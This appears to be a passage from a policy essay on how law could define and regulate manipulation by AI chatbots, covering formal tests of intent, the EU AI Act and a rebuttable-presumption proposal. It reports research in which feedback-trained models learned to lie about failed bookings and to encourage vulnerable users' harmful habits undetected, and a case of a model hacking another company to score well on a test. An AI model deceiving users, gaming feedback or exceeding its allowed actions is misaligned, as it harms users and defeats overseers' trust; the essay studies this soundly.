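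This second problem may be smaller for regulators than it looks. They are unlikely to fine a company for one odd message in a million. But if a chatbot pleads with users in 30 percent of farewells, the behaviour isn't an accident in the sense that worries Carroll and colleagues, whatever its origin. A definition can therefore rely partly on how often a behaviour occurs, instead of on intent, to exclude accidents.

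### Testing a system for intent

A more ambitious approach is to define a system's intent precisely enough to test for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a definition for AI systems. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the system had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

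Suppose a companion chatbot can answer "I should get some sleep" with a plain goodbye or a plea to stay. It earns 1 point if the user stays and loses 0.1 points if it pleads, because a plea is longer than necessary. Users stay 20 percent of the time after a goodbye and 60 percent of the time after a plea.

| Situation | Average score for a plain goodbye | Average score for a plea |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
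| Users stay as often as after a plea, whatever the chatbot writes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Users lose as much sleep as after a plea, whatever the chatbot writes | 0.2 | 0.5 |

As things are, the plea scores higher, so the chatbot pleads. In the second row, the plain goodbye becomes the better choice, because the plea no longer gains anything. In symbols, with *U* for the score, the test is

E[*U* | plea] ≤ E[*U* | plain goodbye, with staying fixed as it would be after the plea]

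Here 0.5 ≤ 0.6, so the chatbot intended the user to stay. In the third row, the plea is still better, so the user's lost sleep was a side effect that the chatbot didn't intend. The definition also excludes outcomes that don't help to explain the choice.

The test also counts the means to an end as intended. If the plea works by making people feel guilty, then users who felt just as guilty after a plain goodbye would stay just as often, and the plain goodbye would score 0.6. By this test, the chatbot therefore intended the guilt. But it didn't intend to harm anyone, so a law against intentional harm wouldn't cover it.

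Ward and colleagues wrote their own definition of intent partly because they found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. For example, a video app's best possible result might be that the user falls asleep with the app still playing. Under the earlier definition, the app could intend that result even though it can't send anyone to sleep. Under the newer definition, a system can only intend outcomes it can influence.

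Another version of the test works for systems whose scores nobody can see. An auditor guarantees the outcome, either in the real world or in the prompt, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

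But the test can also give badly wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. GPT-4 probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Any prompt that guarantees an outcome also changes the conversation in other ways, so an auditor would need to try many wordings.

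An auditor could send the video service's chatbot two messages in separate conversations, "Please cancel this account" and "Please cancel this account. I've already paid for a year on another one." If the chatbot made retention offers only in the first conversation, it probably made them to keep the customer. That still wouldn't show manipulation, because an honest chatbot might also make a good offer to keep a customer.

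The result also depends on which alternative an action is compared with, and experts could dispute that choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who chooses between two jobs with the same pay and takes the one that would impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he took the job for the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he took it only to impress her. A regulator would probably compare a plea with a plain goodbye, while a company might compare it with the pleas its competitors use and find that its own message was no worse.

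### Whose intent?

Even with a perfect test for intent, the law would have to specify whether the developer's, the operator's or the model's intent counts. The developer and the operator could each blame the other or the model.

Intent is often simplest to establish for the operator. If the operator's system prompt tells the chatbot to talk people out of leaving, a regulator has little need for a theory of machine intent. Many models follow such commercial goals without revealing them to customers.

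The best evidence of a developer's intent may be what it rewarded its system for doing. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares a system's goals to a corporate policy and argues that courts could infer a developer's intent from them, much as they already infer people's intentions from patterns of conduct. One of its examples is a reward designed to get around copyright protections. By the same reasoning, a reward for every minute that users stay after saying goodbye would be very strong evidence of intent to manipulate, and much stronger than a reward for a thumbs-up.

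The test by Ward and colleagues could apply to the developer's decision as well as the model's. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at this level, treating an outcome as intentional if it is the reason an algorithm is built the way it is. A regulator could ask whether the company would have trained the model the same way if users had been certain to stay anyway.

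*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that companies can be liable without having intended any particular output, as long as their deliberate decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk. The paper compares this to how the law treats harm by children and domestic animals. It also mentions a case in which an operator switched off a model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security test. The model hacked another company to do so, although nobody had ordered it to.

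That seems a sensible basis for liability, but it no longer really defines manipulation by intent. The company is responsible because it took a foreseeable risk, and someone still has to show by other means that the message was manipulative.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this can happen. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users talked to it and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, without ever telling it to manipulate anyone, then repeated the process with the new version.

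In one set of conversations, the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool failed. The simulated users gave bad feedback when they heard about the error, and they couldn't check whether the booking had worked. The model learned to tell them the booking had worked. In another set, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

At first, all the users in these conversations rewarded harmful replies, which isn't realistic. So the researchers made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from their character descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. An audit with ordinary test customers might find nothing wrong with such a model. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed almost no difference.

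The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety examples, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data in some runs, but this had little success. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. That is more like ordinary persuasion and would be harder to detect.

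Williams and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning and found some plans to manipulate users, which the models nearly always justified as being for the user's own good. The researchers don't draw firm conclusions from these plans, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually produced the reply. It may therefore be weaker evidence of intent than a manager's email. A company could even cite such reasoning in its defence, because it appears to show concern for the user.

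All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the models are now old. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at Meta with real people. The researchers trained a model to write replies that users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. They then compared three versions, each receiving at least a million messages from users.

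The version they trained hardest received 28 percent more hearts, though hearts were still rare, rising from about 0.10 to 0.13 percent of replies. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, apparently because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

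Meta's researchers chose a signal associated with people coming back, but the model learned to end conversations too early. That is hardly manipulation, but it shows how poorly a goal can predict what a model learns. A regulator who knew only the goal might have looked for the wrong behaviour, such as pleading with people to stay.

The booking lies are hard to classify under Noggle's account or the hidden-influence view, because no person tried to mislead the users. Klenk's account fits them better, because the feedback rewarded whatever pleased people, whether or not it gave them good reasons. These results are now public, so a developer that trains on user feedback without checking for manipulation can't easily claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

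### "The objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act doesn't choose between intent and effect. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
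3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "or the effect" seems to make it unnecessary. A company whose model had learned to plead with users might argue that its techniques weren't purposeful. The Act's recitals weaken that argument by stating that the provider or operator needn't have intended to cause significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also state that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it.

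The fourth condition will probably exclude more cases than the second. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes what they call process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that leaves them worse off. Only outcome harm counts towards the fourth condition.

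Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. If the video service's chatbot talks a customer into three more months at €10 a month, the €30 loss is unlikely to count as significant. A companion app that persuades a depressed user to stop seeing friends might well cause significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up many small losses, but it isn't clear whether a court would accept that.

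The fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits. When authorities set the amount, they consider, among other factors, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

### Four cases

The table compares how the three kinds of definition would treat four versions of the video service. The interface standard here covers only steps, buttons and retention attempts.

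| Case | Intent | Effect | Interface standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cancellation screens survive from an old billing system | Not manipulation, unless managers knew and left them there | Manipulation if they stop people leaving | Fails |
| A chatbot cancels immediately when asked, but steers new customers to the dearest plan with warm wording that the company chose for that purpose | Manipulation | Manipulation if an experiment shows that it impairs people's choices | Passes |
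| The system prompt orders the chatbot to talk people out of leaving | Manipulation, or at least an attempt | Depends on whether the chatbot obeys and customers give in | Fails if the chatbot makes too many attempts |
| The company trained its chatbot on customer ratings, and it learned to plead with people who want to leave | Probably not manipulation by the company | Manipulation if the pleas work | Fails if the chatbot pleads too often |

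The old billing system is the strongest argument for an interface standard. Klenk observes in *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* that designs that make cancelling hard don't fit the categories of persuasion, deception or coercion, because they work by exploiting people's habits. Customers need a shorter cancellation process whether or not anyone made it long on purpose, and a regulator can order one without calling the company manipulative.

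The warm wording is the strongest argument for a definition based on intent. Wording can steer customers even when the display stays the same, as in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A mirror test could detect some of this steering if the regulator could change which plan earned the company more. Otherwise, an internal message such as "sound enthusiastic about Premium and bored by Basic" might be the only practical evidence.

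The system prompt shows that intent can exist without any effect. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, one recent model almost never promoted what the operator wanted. If the video service used that model, customers could leave as easily as they could without the company's order. A regulator might still want to act, because the company could switch the next day to a model that followed the order, but an effect-based rule would make the regulator wait until the order had an effect.

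An intent-based rule is weakest when a chatbot has learned to plead with users because pleading earned good ratings. The company wanted those ratings but may not have known how the chatbot was getting them. If the company reads the transcripts and leaves the chatbot running, the case begins to look like deliberate manipulation. But a rule that applied only from that point would give the company a reason not to read the transcripts.

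### A presumption that the company can rebut

No single kind of definition handles all four cases well, so lawmakers could use them at different stages:

1. A regulator measures the product. If it fails a limit, such as one retention attempt per conversation, the law presumes that the product manipulates people.
2. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about purpose and effect. It might show that an extra message protects users, or that customers leave just as often with it as without it.
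3. If the company doesn't succeed, it has to fix the product and compensate customers, whatever it intended.
4. What the company knew and wanted affects the penalty.

Suppose 30 of the 100 customers in the regulator's test faced more than one retention attempt. If the developer had updated the model the week before and the video service hadn't noticed, the service might only have to fix the problem and give refunds. If managers had read complaints for a year and done nothing, they could expect a fine. If they had written the attempts into the system prompt, the fine should be much larger.

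This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the transcripts, the training records and the ability to run experiments on its own customers. An outsider can't easily get any of these. A regulator also doesn't have to settle what a language model intends before helping people who can't cancel.

The law should limit what counts as a rebuttal, though. A company would be tempted to cite high satisfaction scores, but these are weak evidence, because the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to lie when their simulated users rated the lies highly. A randomized comparison with a plain, immediate cancellation would be much better evidence.

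The approach has serious weaknesses. It does little about the warm wording in the second case, because the chatbot passes the measurements and no presumption arises. The regulator would have to prove the effect or the intent under a general ban on manipulation.

Rebutting a presumption also costs money. Amazon could pay for studies and expert witnesses to defend its cancellation process, but a small company with a harmless extra screen might find it cheaper to remove the screen, even if customers liked it. The operator of a compliant chatbot that failed an audit by chance would also have to pay for a rebuttal.

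Linking the penalty to knowledge may encourage managers to stop testing for manipulation or stop recording what they learn. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring regular tests and treating a failure to run them as seriously as ignoring the results. Courts may also object to large fines that rest on a presumption, especially if they regard the fines as punishment. Countries' financial laws differ on whether intent is required. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

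Finally, the law has to specify whom the presumption applies to. The operator is the obvious choice, because it deals with the customers and can switch the chatbot off. But if the pleading comes from the developer's training, the operator may be unable to rebut the presumption or fix the model. It could pass the cost on through its contract with the developer, but a small operator has little power to negotiate such terms. The law could instead require developers to give operators the results of their manipulation tests, and make developers share the liability if they knew about the problem and didn't disclose it.
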